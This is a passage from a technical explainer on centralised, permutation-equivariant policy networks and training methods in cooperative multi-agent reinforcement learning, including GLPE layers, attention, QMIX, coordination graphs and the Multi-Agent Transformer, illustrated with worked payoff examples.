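A stack of equivariant layers is itself equivariant, and stacking overcomes two limits of a single GLPE layer. One limit is that a mean discards information. If robot B observes 3, a single layer gives it the same output whether the team's observations are 1, 3, 5 or 3, 3, 3, because the mean is 3 in both cases. Adding a second layer lets the first in effect act as φ. For example, if a hidden unit in the first layer responds only to observations above 3, the second layer averages that unit's outputs, and the average is positive for 1, 3, 5 and zero for 3, 3, 3.

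The other limit is that the team term shifts every robot's outputs by the same amount. If C's observation changes from 5 to 8, the team term rises from 0.905 to 0.964, which adds 0.059 to both A's and B's outputs. But C's new position might mean that A should turn left and B should keep going. A second layer lets the network treat them differently, because the nonlinear function between the layers acts on the sum of each robot's own term and the team term. The same shift can then activate a hidden unit for A but not for B.

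In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues give the policy memory by making the middle of its three layers a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of recurrent network. Each robot has its own memory, but all robots share the GRU's weights. The published parameter counts match a design in which the GRU has no team term. The robots' memories can still contain information about the team, because the layer before the GRU has already added it.

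### Why a mean, and why tanh?

A sum or a maximum would also make the layer equivariant. Xu and colleagues prefer the mean and the maximum because they are easier to interpret than the sum. For example, the mean of the agents' positions is the team's centre of gravity, and the maximum marks its edge. The mean also stays in the same range as its inputs when the team is large. The tanh limits the size of the team term and makes it nonlinear, which Xu and colleagues expect to help when agents' joint effects are more complicated than a sum.

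Xu and colleagues checked these choices on an artificial task with 5, 10 or 20 agents. Each agent received two random numbers between 0 and the number of agents, and the network had to add the team's mean, sum or maximum to them and return the results. They compared an MLP with six equivariant networks, which used mean, sum or max pooling, each with or without tanh. All seven networks had three layers with 64 hidden units.

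| Quantity to add | Best network |
|---|---|
| Mean | Mean pooling with tanh |
| Sum | Mean pooling without tanh |
| Maximum | Max pooling with tanh |
| Average of all three | Mean pooling with tanh |

Mean pooling beat sum pooling even when the target contained a sum. One likely reason is that each network handled only one team size, so the sum was always a fixed multiple of the mean, and the mean kept the numbers inside the network smaller. The test supports mean pooling with tanh as a general default, but it covered only simple arithmetic, used three random seeds, and did not require any agent to act. Zaheer and colleagues found that max pooling worked better in some of their applications.

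Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the GLPE layer is not a universal approximator, so it cannot represent some equivariant functions. A stack of these layers can represent more. *On Learning Sets of Symmetric Elements* (2020) reports a proof by Segol and Lipman that networks of Deep Sets layers are universal for equivariant functions. GLPE layers are very similar to Deep Sets layers, since tanh is nearly linear close to zero and the mean is a rescaled sum when the team size is fixed. A large enough stack of GLPE layers may therefore be universal too, but this would guarantee little for a network with three layers and 64 hidden units.

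### How many parameters the network needs

Xu and colleagues compared the GLPE network with an MLP by using each as the centralised policy network in QMIX and training it on Spread, the task in which agents must cover landmarks. Both networks had three layers of the same width and no memory.

| Agents | Inputs per agent | MLP parameters | GLPE parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 | 10,900 | 11,650 |
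| 5 | 24 | 13,530 | 12,040 |
| 8 | 33 | 23,720 | 13,190 |

The first layer accounts for most of the difference. With eight agents, the MLP has 8 × 33 = 264 inputs, and connecting them to 64 hidden units takes 16,896 weights. The GLPE network uses one set of 33 × 64 weights for the own term and another for the team term, for a total of 4,224. By the same arithmetic, 30 agents would require about 204,000 parameters with an MLP and 21,600 with a GLPE network.

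The GLPE version earned higher rewards than the MLP at all three team sizes. It was only 7% larger than the MLP with four agents and was smaller with five and eight, so network size alone is unlikely to explain its advantage.

A GLPE network also has at most twice as many parameters as a distributed policy with the same layers, because the own term is identical to a layer of the distributed policy and the team term needs no more weights than the own term. In the versions with memory, the increase is smaller when the GRU holds more of the network's weights. On Spread with four agents, the GRU holds most of them and the increase is 6%. On the SMAC map 27m_vs_30m, where 27 marines fight 30, the long observations make the first layer much larger and the increase is 47%.

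### Attention as a separate summary for each agent

A GLPE layer gives every robot the same summary of the team. Self-attention, the central operation of the Transformer architecture, gives each robot its own. The network first turns each robot's features into three vectors with shared weights: a query, a key and a value. To update robot A, it takes the following steps:

1. It multiplies A's query by each robot's key to obtain one score per robot, and divides the scores by a constant, the square root of the key length.
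2. It applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. It adds up the robots' values, each multiplied by its weight.

For example, suppose the robots again observe 1, 3 and 5, and each query, key and value is a single number. A robot that observes x has the query (x − 3)/2, the key x − 3 and the value x.

| Robot | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Attention summary | Mean pooling |
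|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 1.30 | 3 |
| B | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 3.00 | 3 |
| C | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 | 4.70 | 3 |

The summaries for robots A and C each mostly reflect that robot's own side of the team. Robot B's query is 0, so all its scores are equal and its summary is the plain mean. Mean pooling is therefore a special case of attention, and the network can reproduce it by setting all queries to 0.

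Reordering the robots reorders the rows and columns of the table of weights but doesn't change the weight linking each pair. *Permutation Robustness Is Not Enough* (Thakur and Singhal, 2026) uses this fact to prove that self-attention is equivariant. If X is the table of the robots' features, with one row per robot, reordering the robots with a permutation matrix P gives PX. The queries, keys and values become PQ, PK and PV, and the table of weights W becomes PWPᵀ. Since Pᵀ undoes the reordering, the output is PWPᵀPV = P(WV), which is the original output in the new order.

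The encoder of the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) uses self-attention to read all the agents' observations. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) represents the team as a sequence and uses each agent's position to treat agents differently. This lets one network control different kinds of agents, but makes the agents' order matter.

*Bridging MARL to SARL* (Zhao, Gao and Li, 2026) removes the position codes from the encoder of its Consensus Multi-Agent Transformer, which makes the encoder equivariant. The network then computes several weighted averages of the agents' features, with softmax weights over the agents, and combines them into one invariant vector of fixed length. It processes this vector further, joins it to each agent's own features, and passes the result to a shared MLP that chooses the agent's action. As in a GLPE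 layer, each action depends on a part from the agent itself and a part from the team, but the MLP is not limited to adding the two.

Zhuofan Xu, lead author of the GLPE work, defended a doctoral thesis on equivariant architectures in December 2025. The thesis's exploratory directions include attention-based equivariant modules, according to *PhD Defense* (2025), an announcement from LMF, the French laboratory where Xu worked.

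### Position codes and identical robots

Many Transformers add to each input a learned code that depends on the input's position in the list. Moving a robot to a different position changes its code, so the network is no longer equivariant. Thakur and Singhal measured this effect on Spread with a centralised attention policy for three agents. Listing the agents in random order changed an average of 50% of their preferred actions.

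They then added a penalty to the training objective for outputs that changed with the order. A weak penalty reduced the share of changed actions to 20%, but the three agents chose the same action as one another in 74% of steps, up from 19%. A policy that gives all agents the same output incurs no penalty, even if it does not coordinate them.

With four agents, the same penalty made every agent choose the same action at every step. That run still had the highest reward of the six four-agent runs, but each setting had only one random seed, so the rewards are weak evidence. Thakur and Singhal suggest that architectures with built-in equivariance may not need a strong penalty.

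A network with built-in equivariance must give two robots with identical inputs the same action probabilities, because swapping them leaves the input unchanged. This is a problem if the best plan is for one to move and the other to wait. *Positional Attention-based Graph Neural Network for Learning Permutation Non-equivariant Wireless Policies* (2026) finds that the policy to be learned in a wireless setting is not always equivariant. It attaches a position code to the input and reorders the code along with the rest of the input, so that an equivariant network can represent the policy.

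Similarly, each agent's input in Xu and colleagues' experiments includes an identity code, a list of zeros with a single 1 in the agent's own place. The network remains equivariant if each agent's code moves with its observation, but it can learn different behaviour for agents 1 and 2, so their actions may change if they exchange codes but keep their observations.

### Graph networks

A graph network connects only some pairs of agents, for instance robots within five metres of each other. Each layer combines each agent's features with a summary of its neighbours' features. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that its graph layer is equivariant if and only if the neighbour summary is invariant. When the order of the agents changes, each agent must keep its links to the same neighbours.

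If every agent is linked to every other and the summary is a mean, a graph layer is very close to a GLPE layer. If the network learns a weight for each link, the layer is close to self-attention. Information travels one link per layer, so in a three-layer network an agent's action can depend only on agents at most three links away. If some agents are further apart than that, the policy is no longer fully centralised, because part of the joint observation cannot affect some agents' actions.

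Graph networks can also distinguish between different kinds of agents. *Local-Canonicalization Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Sample-Efficient and Generalizable Swarm Robot Control* (2026) describes a policy for robot swarms that has a separate graph encoder for each role. The policy is equivariant among robots with the same role, so swapping two pursuers in the list only swaps their outputs.

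### Padding and masks

Even a network that accepts any number of agents usually needs padding during training, because graphics processors work on batches of examples that normally need the same shape. To put teams of three and five robots in one batch, a designer can add two rows of zeros to the smaller team's observations, along with a mask that marks real robots with 1 and padding with 0.

The network must use the mask wherever one robot's observation affects another's output. Without the mask, the padded observations 1, 3, 5, 0, 0 have a mean of 1.8, and robot A's output in the earlier GLPE example would fall from 2.905 to 2.716. A masked mean divides by the number of real robots and gives 3. In an attention layer, setting the scores of padded rows to minus infinity gives them a weight of 0. The learning algorithm must also ignore the actions the network produces for padded rows.

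Masking preserves equivariance if the mask is reordered in the same way as the robots. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Movable Antenna-aided Cell-Free Massive MIMO Systems* (2026) proves that a masked attention layer is equivariant, including when each agent keeps only a fixed number of its highest attention scores.

Padding also lets an MLP handle teams of different sizes up to a chosen maximum. An MLP with 20 slots can control 10 robots by leaving 10 slots empty, but it can't control 21. It still has separate weights for each slot, and its outputs depend on the order in which the robots are listed. If the last few slots are nearly always empty during training, their weights are trained on few examples.

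### What each design can express, and at what cost

The designs differ in what information reaches each agent and in how the amount of computation grows with the number of agents, n.

| Design | How the team affects agent i's features in one layer | Does the order matter? | Computation per layer, for a fixed layer width |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | Any weighted sum of all observations | Yes | Proportional to n in the first and last layers |
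| GLPE | One team mean, the same for every agent | No | Proportional to n |
| Graph network | A summary of agent i's neighbours | No | Proportional to n plus the number of links |
| Self-attention | A weighted average specific to agent i | No, without position codes | A part proportional to n and a part proportional to n² |

The table applies when each agent's observation has a fixed length. The compute an MLP needs can also grow faster than shown, because a larger team may need wider hidden layers.

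A GLPE network can easily compute something that is the same for every robot, such as whether any robot is near the workstation. One hidden unit can respond to robots near the workstation, and its mean across all robots is above zero if there are any. Whether another robot is nearby, however, depends on which robot is being considered. A GLPE network could divide the floor into regions and use a separate hidden unit for each, but this takes many units. Attention can compare robot A's query directly with the other robots' keys and give the robots near A most of the weight.

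Each attention layer computes a score for every ordered pair of agents, including each agent with itself, which makes 100 scores for ten robots and 10,000 for a hundred. *SPECTra* criticises attention, and graph networks with many links, for requiring a lot of computation. Computing 100 scores takes little computation, so the main reason to prefer a GLPE layer for a team of ten would be its simplicity.

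### When each observation grows with the team

An agent-number-agnostic network can apply its weights to any number of agents, but only if each agent's observation has a fixed length. In many benchmarks it doesn't. On SMAC's 27m_vs_30m map, each marine observes:

- 4 numbers for the directions in which it can move
- 5 for each of the 30 enemies: distance, relative position (2 numbers), health and whether the marine can attack it
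- 5 for each of its 26 allies: distance, relative position (2 numbers), health and whether the marine can see it
- 1 for its own health

This makes 285 numbers per marine and 7,695 for the whole team. If both armies doubled, the joint observation would become about four times as long, because twice as many marines would each observe about twice as much. The number of actions also grows, since there is a separate attack action for each enemy. A GLPE network trained on this map would therefore not fit a battle between two teams of eight. Spread has a similar problem, because each agent observes every landmark and there are as many landmarks as agents. Xu and colleagues' identity codes also get longer as the team grows.

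The solution is to treat each observation as a set too. *UPDeT* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) splits a marine's observation into entities: the marine itself, each ally and each enemy. One shared layer turns every entity's numbers into a vector of the same length. Self-attention then relates these vectors to one another and to another vector that carries the marine's memory. The network needs no more weights for 27m_vs_30m, which has 57 entities per observation, than for a battle between two teams of three, which has six.

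UPDeT deals with the growing number of actions by linking actions to entities. The network calculates the value of attacking enemy 7 from its final vector for enemy 7. If an entity has several actions, a shared layer converts its vector into one value for each action. If allies have no corresponding actions, the network discards their final vectors, but attention has already passed their information to the other entities' vectors. The environment masks out attacks on dead enemies so that no marine selects one.

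Hu and colleagues use this network for each agent separately, as the individual value function in VDN, QMIX or QTRAN (another value decomposition method), so the policy is distributed. A centralised policy could instead use a shared entity network to condense each marine's observation into a fixed-length vector, then use GLPE or attention layers to exchange information between the marines. To estimate the value of an attack on enemy 7, the policy could combine the attacking marine's final vector with that marine's vector for the enemy. The number of weights would not depend on the number of marines or enemies if the designer also removed the identity codes or gave them a fixed length.

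## How is a centralised policy trained without searching every joint action?

A GLPE network for ten warehouse robots returns five numbers for each robot, 50 in total, but the team receives only one reward for its joint action. The learning algorithm must use that reward to correct the 50 numbers without comparing all 9,765,625 joint actions. CTDE algorithms already do this for distributed policies. Xu and colleagues reuse them in Centralized Permutation Equivariant (CPE) learning, which keeps an algorithm's mixing network or centralised critic and replaces only the distributed policy network with a GLPE network.

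### QMIX with joint observations

In QMIX, the recipe changes one input:

standard QMIX: Q_tot = f( Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) )

CPE version: Q_tot = f( Q₁(h, a₁), …, Qₙ(h, aₙ) )

Here f is the mixing network, or mixer. For each step in its stored experience, the algorithm does the following:

1. It runs the GLPE network on the joint history to get five values for each robot.
2. It feeds the values of the ten actions the robots took into the mixer, which returns Q_tot.
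3. It finds each robot's highest-valued action at the next joint history and estimates the team value of those ten actions together, using an older copy of the networks.
4. It multiplies this estimate by γ, adds the reward, and adjusts the mixer and the GLPE network to bring Q_tot closer to the result.

Step 3 would normally require a search over all joint actions. Raising one robot's value never lowers Q_tot, so each of the ten robots can instead pick the highest-valued of its five actions, and the resulting joint action maximises Q_tot. The robots choose actions the same way after training, when they no longer need the mixer but still need the joint observation.

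### What a monotonic mixer cannot represent

Sharing observations lets robot A use B's position, but A's values still don't depend on what B is about to do. So QMIX cannot reproduce reward tables like the one in the two-component repair game, a limit that *QMIX* (2018) acknowledges.

*MAVEN* (2019) points out that the resulting policy can still be optimal. Suppose the agents in the two-bit game share their bits and both bits are 0, so they score 1 for equal answers and 0 otherwise. Each agent's best answer depends on the other's, so no monotonic mixer can reproduce the four rewards. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) shows that one of the closest approximations assigns 1 to one winning pair of answers and 1/3 to the other three pairs, so agents that follow these values still win.

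In other cases the closest approximation leads to the wrong action. Suppose robots A and B stand next to a heavy shelf, and both see everything. They earn 5 if they lift it together, but if only one lifts, the shelf falls and they lose 20.

| | B lifts | B waits | B turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lifts | 5 | −20 | −20 |
| A waits | −20 | 0 | 0 |
| A turns | −20 | 0 | 0 |

QMIX minimises the squared error of its estimates. Suppose all nine entries count equally. If both robots rank lifting first, the mixer can assign the joint lift its true value of 5, but it must then assign lifting alone at least as high a value as neither robot lifting. The error is smallest when it assigns −10 to the other eight entries, which gives a total squared error of 8 × 10² = 800. If both robots rank lifting last, the mixer can assign the four zeros correctly and −15 to the other five entries, for an error of 20²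 + 4 × 5² = 500. No other ranking gives a smaller error, so the robots leave the shelf alone and earn 0.

Rashid and colleagues use a table of the same shape with payoffs of 8, −12 and 0. With those numbers, the mixer can assign 8 to the best joint action and −6 to every other, which ranks the best action first and gives a squared error of 288, compared with 400 for the approximation they print. The closest approximation fails to rank the best action first only if the penalty is larger relative to that action's payoff.

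Their remedy is to weight errors on the best joint action more heavily than errors on the others. In the shelf example, if the other eight entries have a weight of 0.1, the weighted error is 80 when both robots rank lifting first and about 179 when they rank it last. Rashid and colleagues prove that a small enough weight on the other joint actions always recovers the best one. Since the best joint action isn't known in advance, one practical version gives full weight to any joint action whose value from the mixer seems too low compared with the estimate from a second network without the monotonic constraint. Amato notes that the convergence proof does not extend to partial observability or neural network approximations.

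QPLEX can represent the shelf table exactly. It starts from the best joint action's value, 5, and subtracts a weighted shortfall for each robot that doesn't lift, where the weights can depend on the joint action. If each robot's shortfall is 1, a weight of 25 when only one robot lifts gives 5 − 25 = −20, and weights of 2.5 each when neither lifts give 5 − 2.5 − 2.5 = 0.

### One advantage for the whole team

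Actor-critic methods avoid the search over joint actions in a different way. Under a factored policy, the probability of a joint action is the product of the agents' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The policy gradient is therefore

E[ A(h, a) × ( ∇ log π₁(a₁ | h) + … + ∇ log πₙ(aₙ | h) ) ].

The advantage A(h, a) measures how much better the joint action a was than the policy's average at joint history h. The algorithm needs only the actions the team took, so it doesn't compare them with all the alternatives.

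The drawback is that the same advantage multiplies every agent's term. If robot 3 makes a delivery while robot 7 blocks an aisle, and the overall result is better than expected, both actions become more probable. These errors average out over many samples, but larger teams need more samples. Suppose each robot's action independently raises or lowers the team's return by 1 with equal probability. In a team of ten, the other nine robots' combined contribution has a standard deviation of √9 = 3, three times the effect of the robot's own action. In a team of 101, the standard deviation is ten times that effect.

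Separate updates can also lead the team to a poor joint action, as Bhustali and colleagues suspected of DCMAC. In their Climb Game, two agents observe nothing and receive these rewards:

| | Agent 1 picks a | Agent 1 picks b | Agent 1 picks c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 picks a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 picks b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 picks c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

JAC, with its full joint output, consistently found the reward of 11, whereas DCMAC, with its factored policy, consistently settled on 7. A likely reason is that c has the highest average reward for each agent while both choose at random. Once agent 1 mostly picks c, agent 2 does best with b, and agent 1 then does best with b too. When both pick b, neither can gain by changing its action alone.

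### Why the old training components still help

A critic removes some of the noise from the team's advantage. If several requested shelves happen to be nearby, the team will probably earn a high return whatever the robots do. Subtracting the critic's estimate of the return removes this effect, but it doesn't separate one robot's contribution from another's.

COMA, an older CTDE method, does separate them. It estimates the value of the joint action, then subtracts the average value the team would have had if robot i had drawn its action afresh from its policy while the others kept theirs:

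Aᵢ(h, a) = Q(h, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | h) Q(h, aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ),

where the sum runs over robot i's possible actions aᵢ′, and a₋ᵢ stands for the other robots' actions. In the example with independent contributions of ±1, and with both actions equally likely, an accurate critic would recover each robot's own ±1 without any noise from the others. Amato says that newer methods tend to outperform COMA.

QMIX's mixer also distributes credit, because the correction to each robot's value depends on how strongly the mixer weights that robot in the current state. Xu and colleagues argue that this gives the network a more detailed training signal than a single team target. Mixers and critics can also use the simulator's full state, which may include a shelf that no robot can see. Both arguments are plausible, but Xu and colleagues' main experiments always keep the mixer or critic, so they don't show how much either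 contributes once the policy is centralised.

Amato warns that a critic that takes only the state as input can be biased, because the policy acts on histories while the critic averages over all the histories that lead to the same state. This bias can occur even with a centralised policy if the joint history doesn't reveal the full state. A mixer that uses the state avoids this bias because the values it combines still depend on the histories.

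### One probability ratio or many

PPO limits each policy update using the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one. With a clipping parameter of 0.2, the limits on this ratio are 0.8 and 1.2. If an action turned out well and its ratio has passed 1.2, that sample no longer pushes the probability up.

MAPPO calculates and clips a separate ratio for each agent, and its CPE version keeps this method. Liu and Liu (2024), in *JointPPO*, instead treated the team as a single agent and clipped one ratio for the joint action. This joint ratio is the product of the agents' ratios, so small changes multiply:

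| Agents | Joint ratio if every agent's ratio is 1.02 | Equal ratio per agent that brings the joint ratio to 1.2 | Joint ratio if every agent's ratio is 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 1.200 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.037 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.018 | 6.2 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.009 | 38.3 |

If each of twenty agents becomes 2% more likely to choose its action, the joint ratio rises to 1.49, well past the limit. If the joint action turned out well, the sample then no longer contributes to any agent's update. Separate ratios avoid this but limit the team much more loosely, because all twenty agents can stay within their own limits while the joint action becomes 38 times as probable.

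In the table, all the ratios move in the same direction. If ten agents have a ratio of 1.02 and ten have 0.98, the joint ratio is 0.996. A limit on the joint ratio can also allow one agent's ratio to change a lot. If one agent has a ratio of 1.3 and the other nineteen have 0.99, the joint ratio is only 1.07.

Liu and Liu used the joint ratio to train 27 agents. Their method, JointPPO, won 100% of its test battles on SMAC's 27m_vs_30m map, compared with 91% for MAPPO. However, JointPPO also chooses actions autoregressively with a Transformer, so the comparison doesn't show which kind of ratio is better.

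Their tests on another map, MMM2, suggest that the size and number of updates need careful tuning. Reusing each batch of experience more times improved the final win rate up to a point, beyond which training collapsed. A smaller clipping parameter generally gave better results, and training was unstable with a value of 0.2 and five passes over each batch.

### Why HAPPO does not fit the recipe

Xu and colleagues' method works with CTDE algorithms that update all the agents' policies together. HAPPO, another multi-agent version of PPO, updates them one at a time, with each update taking the earlier ones into account. Its guarantee that the team's performance never gets worse depends on this sequential updating and on a theorem that splits the team's advantage into one part per agent.

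All agents in a GLPE network share its weights, so an update meant for agent 1 also changes what agents 2 to 10 do before their turns come. Giving each agent its own network that reads the joint observation, as DDMAC (a variant of DCMAC) does, would solve this. But each added agent would then need a new network, so this would give up the main advantage of the GLPE design.

### Coordination graphs

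An older approach does search for the best joint action, but makes the search easier by assuming that only some pairs of agents affect each other's choices. Amato traces these coordination graphs to work by Guestrin and colleagues in 2001. Ding, Tang and Jing (2025), in *Action Dependency Graphs for Globally Optimal Coordinated Reinforcement Learning*, define them by a sum, written here with the joint history in place of the state:

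Q(h, a) = Σ Qᵢ(h, aᵢ) + Σ Qᵢⱼ(h, aᵢ, aⱼ).

The first sum covers the agents and the second covers the linked pairs. In the shelf example, a link between A and B is enough, because the pair's table can store all nine rewards exactly. For ten robots with five actions each, linking every pair would take 45 tables of 25 entries. Together, these tables are far smaller than a table of every joint action, but they cannot represent a bonus that the team earns only when three particular robots act together.

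The team still has to find the joint action with the highest sum. One exact method, variable elimination, removes one agent at a time. Suppose the ten robots stand in a line and only neighbours are linked. For each of robot 9's five actions, the method finds robot 10's best reply and adds the value of that reply to robot 9's table. It then removes robot 10 and repeats the step with robots 9 and 8. After nine such steps, each covering 25 pairs of actions, only robot 1 remains. Robot 1 takes the action with the highest total, and each robot after it takes the best reply already found to the previous robot's action.

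With every pair linked, robot 10's best reply depends on all nine other robots, so the first step alone would need a table with 5⁹ = 1,953,125 entries. Max-Sum, also known as Max-Plus, avoids such tables by passing messages between linked agents about the value of each action. However, according to *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the messages may never settle if the graph contains loops, as it does when three or more agents are all linked to one another. The paper's method makes each message change more gradually to help them settle. For exploration, it adds random noise to the value tables before the messages start, because randomising each agent's action afterwards would disrupt the coordinated choice.

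Later work uses neural networks to estimate the tables. *Deep Coordination Graphs* (2019) estimates a payoff table for each linked pair of agents in both orders and averages the two, so that swapping the agents only swaps the table's rows and columns. The method is mainly meant to overcome relative overgeneralisation, in which agents abandon their part in a good joint action because it goes badly while their partners still act at random. In the shelf example, when B acts at random, lifting earns robot A an average of −11.7 and waiting earns −6.7, so A may learn to avoid lifting while B is still learning to help. A pair table can record that lifting together is good even though lifting alone is bad.

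Researchers have also tried to learn which agents to link. *Deep Meta Coordination Graphs for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an approach that uses self-attention to weight the link between every pair of agents. *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026) describes other methods that keep only a few links and change them with the situation. *Action-Graph Policies* (2026) links individual actions instead of whole agents. Its network passes information among all the agents' possible actions, so each agent can consider how these actions are related without the network listing any joint actions.

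Ding and colleagues use the graph to decide which agents need to know one another's choices. They prove that a policy can reach the global optimum even if each agent waits for only a few others, provided these dependencies match the coordination graph and no agent can improve the result given the choices it sees. Their proof assumes that every agent sees the full state. For ten robots in a line, each would need to know only the action of the robot before it.

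## Should the agents' actions be chosen at once or one after another?

In the Climb Game, DCMAC's factored policy converged to a reward of 7 although 11 was possible, probably because each agent learned its own part separately. The table below also shows each action's average reward when the other agent picks its three actions equally often.

| | Agent 1 picks a | Agent 1 picks b | Agent 1 picks c | Average for agent 2 |
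|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 picks a | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Agent 2 picks b | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.7 |
| Agent 2 picks c | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.7 |
| Average for agent 1 | −6.3 | −7.7 | 3.7 | |

Action a looks bad at first because a partner that picks at random makes the reward −30 a third of the time, so both agents start to pick c more often. Once agent 1 picks c more than 92% of the time and splits the rest evenly between a and b, agent 2 earns more from b than from c, and the team's reward rises from 5 to 6. Once agent 2 picks b more than 83% of the time and otherwise c, agent 1 also earns more from b than from c, and the team's reward rises to 7.

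Learning stops at (b, b), which is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can gain by changing its own action alone. For agent 1, a becomes the best action only when agent 2 picks a at least 77% of the time. The pair (a, a) is also a Nash equilibrium, but the agents would have to switch to it together.

Bhustali and colleagues had the agents play the game 25 times in a row, so the best possible return was 275. They trained each method with 30 random seeds.

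| Method | How it represents the choice | Return over 25 steps |
|---|---|---|
| JAC | One probability per joint action | 275 |
| DDQN | One value per joint action | 275 |
| DCMAC | Factored policy | 175 |
| IACC-PS | Distributed policy with a centralised critic | Often 175, with 275 only in outlier runs |
| QMIX-PS | Monotonic mix of the agents' values | 275 only in outlier runs |
| VDN-PS | Sum of the agents' values | At most 150 |

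Since the game has no observations, the methods with centralised information had no advantage. The best VDN-PS run estimated the value of the action pair (a, a) as about −9 and chose a pair worth 6, because a sum of separate values for each agent cannot represent action a being good with one action by the other agent and terrible with another.

### What a factored policy can represent

DCMAC's failure is a learning failure, since a factored policy can represent any deterministic joint action, including (a, a). It cannot represent a random choice that the agents make together, such as (a, a) half the time and (b, b) the other half. If each agent independently picks a or b with equal probability, they mismatch half the time and earn −10.5 on average, compared with 9 for the coordinated mixture.

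A mixture of joint actions never has a higher expected reward than the best joint action in it, so this limit doesn't reduce the reward once training has found the best joint action. It matters during training, when the policy has to try joint actions to learn about them. JAC keeps a separate probability for each of the nine pairs. When all pairs are equally likely, the average reward is −3.4, and the reward for (a, a) exceeds that by the most, so its probability rises fastest. DCMAC has only one probability of a for each agent, and the two rewards of −30 lower these probabilities.

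An autoregressive policy lets agent 1 pick first and gives agent 2 a separate reply to each of agent 1's actions. Agent 1 still moves away from *a* at first, because agent 2 replies at random. As agent 2 learns to answer *a* with *a*, agent 1 gains more from picking *a*. If both follow the exact average gradient from uniform play, agent 1's probability of picking *a* falls from 33% to about 20%, then recovers, and the team ends with a reward of 11. With noisy samples, agent 1 might abandon *a* before agent 2 has learned the right reply.

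Choosing in turn also helps a permutation-equivariant network that has no identity codes. Suppose two robots with identical inputs face a narrow aisle and exactly one should enter. An equivariant factored policy must give both the same probability p of entering, so exactly one enters with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If the second robot's choice can depend on the first's, the pair can succeed every time.

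### How MAT chooses actions in turn

The best-known autoregressive policy for cooperative teams is the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT) of Wen and colleagues. Its encoder reads the joint observation, and its decoder picks the actions. In their formal model, the reward and the next joint observation depend only on the current joint observation and joint action, so the policy needs no memory.

For ten warehouse robots, the encoder takes ten observations and returns ten vectors, ô₁ to ô₁₀. Each encoder block applies self-attention and then an MLP. The block also adds its input back to its output, which makes a deep network easier to train.

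The encoder learns by predicting the team's return. It produces one estimate V from each robot's vector, and training minimises the average over robots and time steps of

[ r + γ V̄(ôᵢ′) − V(ôᵢ) ]².

Here r is the shared reward, ôᵢ′ is robot i's vector at the next step, and V̄ is an older copy of the network that changes only every few epochs. MAT takes the mean of the ten estimates as the value of the joint observation and uses it to estimate the advantage of the team's joint action.

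The decoder starts from a start symbol and the ten encoded observations, and returns probabilities for robot 1's actions. The controller draws an action from these and feeds it back into the decoder, which then returns probabilities for robot 2, and so on. Robot 4's probabilities, for instance, are

π(a₄ | ô₁, …, ô₁₀, a₁, a₂, a₃).

The robots still move simultaneously, because the controller finishes all ten choices before sending any of them out.

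Each decoder block contains two attention steps. The first relates the chosen actions to one another, and the second relates them to the encoded observations. Both use a mask that gives zero weight to later positions, so robot 4's output cannot depend on what robots 5 to 10 do.

The mask also makes training faster than use. During use, robot 4 has to wait for three earlier actions, so ten robots require ten decoder passes. During training, the stored experience already contains the whole joint action, so the decoder can take the start symbol and a₁ to a₉ together and return all ten sets of probabilities in one pass.

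Like MAPPO, MAT has a separate probability ratio ρᵢ for each robot i, here with both probabilities conditional on the same earlier actions. The algorithm maximises the average over robots and time steps of

min( ρᵢ Â, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â ),

where ε is the clipping parameter and  is the estimated advantage of the joint action. All ten robots share the same Â.

### Splitting the team's advantage

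Wen and colleagues justify this design with the multi-agent advantage decomposition theorem, which comes from earlier work on HAPPO. Let Q(o, a₁, …, aₘ) be the expected return if the first m agents take the given actions and the others follow the current policy. With no actions given, this is V(o), the value of the joint observation. With all n given, it is the value of the joint action. Agent m's own advantage is the change that its action makes:

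Aₘ = Q(o, a₁, …, aₘ) − Q(o, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁).

The theorem states that these advantages add up to the advantage of the joint action. For three agents, the sum is

[Q(o, a₁) − V(o)] + [Q(o, a₁, a₂) − Q(o, a₁)] + [Q(o, a₁, a₂, a₃) − Q(o, a₁, a₂)].

Q(o, a₁) and Q(o, a₁, a₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave Q(o, a₁, a₂, a₃) − V(o), the joint advantage. The same cancellation works for any number of agents, in any order, and requires no assumption about the reward.

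In the Climb Game under uniform play, V is −3.44. If agent 1 picks c and agent 2 picks b, they earn 6, so the joint advantage is 9.44. The order determines how the agents share it:

| Who picks first | First agent's advantage | Second agent's advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 (picks c) | 7.11 | 2.33 | 9.44 |
| Agent 2 (picks b) | −2.22 | 11.67 | 9.44 |

The theorem implies that if each agent in turn finds an action with a positive advantage, given the earlier agents' actions, the joint action is better than the policy's average. This search goes through each agent's actions once, so the number of actions to check grows only linearly with the number of agents.

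The joint action found this way may not be the best. When agents maximise in turn, the Climb Game is a counterexample to Wen and colleagues' claim that maximising each agent's own advantage is equivalent to maximising the joint advantage. Starting from uniform play, if agent 1 goes first, it picks c and agent 2 answers with b, for a reward of 6. If agent 2 goes first, it picks c and agent 1 answers with c, for a reward of 5. Neither order reaches the best reward, 11, because the first agent judges a by the other agent's current random replies.

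### What the improvement guarantee covers

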